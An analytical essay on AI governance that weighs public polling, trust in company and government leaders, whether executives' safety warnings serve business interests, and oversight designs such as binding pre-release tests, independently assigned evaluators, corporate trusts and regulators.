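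| Gallup, 2025 | About 3,100 American adults, spring 2025 | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI faster with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |

The first two results are almost the same and come from different questions, so they don't show which side Americans would choose. Someone could expect the government to write clumsy rules and still prefer them to no rules. The Gallup result suggests that many people feel this way. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety.

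In the international poll, just over a third of people in the typical country trusted the United States to regulate AI well, which is a problem for plans that put Washington in charge. Many more trusted the European Union, perhaps because it had passed a law, or because people like it for other reasons. A popular institution can still be incompetent, though. The pollsters also did not ask people to choose between a treaty and a pact among companies, and they conducted all the interviews before the attack on Hugging Face.

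### From one untrustworthy leader to another

A leader's untrustworthiness is a reason to choose the other arrangement only if that arrangement relies less on untrustworthy people, and often it doesn't. People often overlook this condition when they reject an arrangement because they distrust a leader.

People who distrust Altman may want an American agency to make his decisions instead, but the agency would have little independence if the president could replace its members whenever they displeased him. Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law was meant to protect them from removal without good cause. Leaving the decisions with the companies may appeal to people who distrust Trump, but it requires trusting Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. MacAskill's international project would require trust in both political and corporate leaders, because governments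 would control it and one of today's companies would probably build the AI.

The number of people who have to be trustworthy matters too. If a pact needs the leaders of four companies to keep their word, and each is 70% likely to do so independently of the others, all four will keep it only 24% of the time. A treaty between two governments, each 50% likely to comply, would hold 25% of the time. An observer could therefore trust every chief executive more than either government and still have no reason to prefer the pact. If each party also watches the others and leaves when one of them cheats, the agreement's chances of holding depend even more on the least reliable member.

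If a leader wants the power to decide alone, and the alternative would make him persuade people who don't depend on him, doubts about his honesty do favour the alternative. Marcus's argument has this form, so it supports outside review of OpenAI's riskiest releases, but not necessarily review by the UN, the White House or any other particular body.

### Do safety warnings serve the companies?

Many critics think that company leaders warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. Saying that a product could threaten humanity makes it sound powerful enough to be worth paying for. Strict rules could also keep smaller competitors out, and a slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead.

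Whether rules favor large AI companies over small ones depends on their details. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $10 million for an audit. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million in the same period. If the rule applied only above a high compute threshold, the start-up would pay nothing. OpenAI's 2023 essay and Amodei's proposal both include such a threshold, which makes them less useful for excluding small companies, though the rules could still hurt a company about to reach the frontier.

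Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem. He writes that people worry because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real". This is a fair reply to executives who want him to sound more cheerful, but it doesn't answer the critics, because it assumes the risks are as serious as he says.

There is better evidence that the warnings aren't just advertising, though it doesn't show that the leaders' estimates of the danger are right. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, when he worked at Google and had no company of his own to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. METR's account of the July attack doesn't rely on any chief executive's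 word.

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading AI companies. Almost everyone in the industry has a financial stake, so having one is not enough to discredit a speaker.

A warning can be true even if it serves the interests of the leader giving it, so it makes sense to look for self-interest mainly in the remedy he proposes. A leader who warns of disaster asks for much more trust if he proposes a body that his own company funds, staffs and can leave at any time than if he proposes tests that could block its next model. Amodei's proposal for binding tests meets this standard fairly well, but the planned Standards Authority, which has no announced enforcement powers, doesn't meet it yet.

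### Designs that need less trust

A useful exercise is to assume that every leader involved is lying and see what would still work.

If a company may proceed unless its chief executive decides to stop, the public depends on him to notice the danger and act on it. His honesty matters less if an outside tester must approve the model first, because he then gains nothing by keeping quiet. Amodei's plan for binding tests before release works this way. Risky internal tests, like the one behind the July attack, would need similar approval.

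Adding people who can report violations also helps, provided each can do so alone. Suppose four evaluators watch a company and each is 50% likely to report a serious violation. If they decide independently, at least one will report it 94% of the time. In the pact between four companies, by contrast, a single dishonest member was enough to cause failure. But the evaluators are not independent if the company chooses and pays them all. The companies could pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the evaluators, so that no evaluator would lose a contract over an unwelcome finding. Whistleblowers would be another source of reports if the law protected them from dismissal and lawsuits.

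A body with the power to stop a company must also be able to withstand the reaction when it uses that power. OpenAI designed its non-profit board so that the public would not have to trust the chief executive or the investors. In 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week because employees, many of whom expected to profit from their shares, could threaten to leave and continue their work elsewhere. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint directors. As the company described it in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. The trust has never publicly overruled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so its ability to do so is untested. A regulator would be in a stronger position, since employees can't escape a law by moving to a competitor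 in the same country.

Governments need limits as well. Amodei writes that AI may soon be so powerful that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". His plan would let officials block a model only because of the four listed dangers, and would include safeguards against political favouritism. A company could presumably challenge a decision in court, and publishing the test results would make it harder for a president to punish a developer he disliked. In an international agreement, inspectors from several countries could also guard against favouritism, because a finding that both the United States and China accept is unlikely to favour either.

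Someone would still have to appoint the evaluators, regulators and judges, and a determined president could choose badly. But appointments are usually public, so critics can examine the candidates, whereas outsiders may never learn that a chief executive ignored a warning about an unreleased model.
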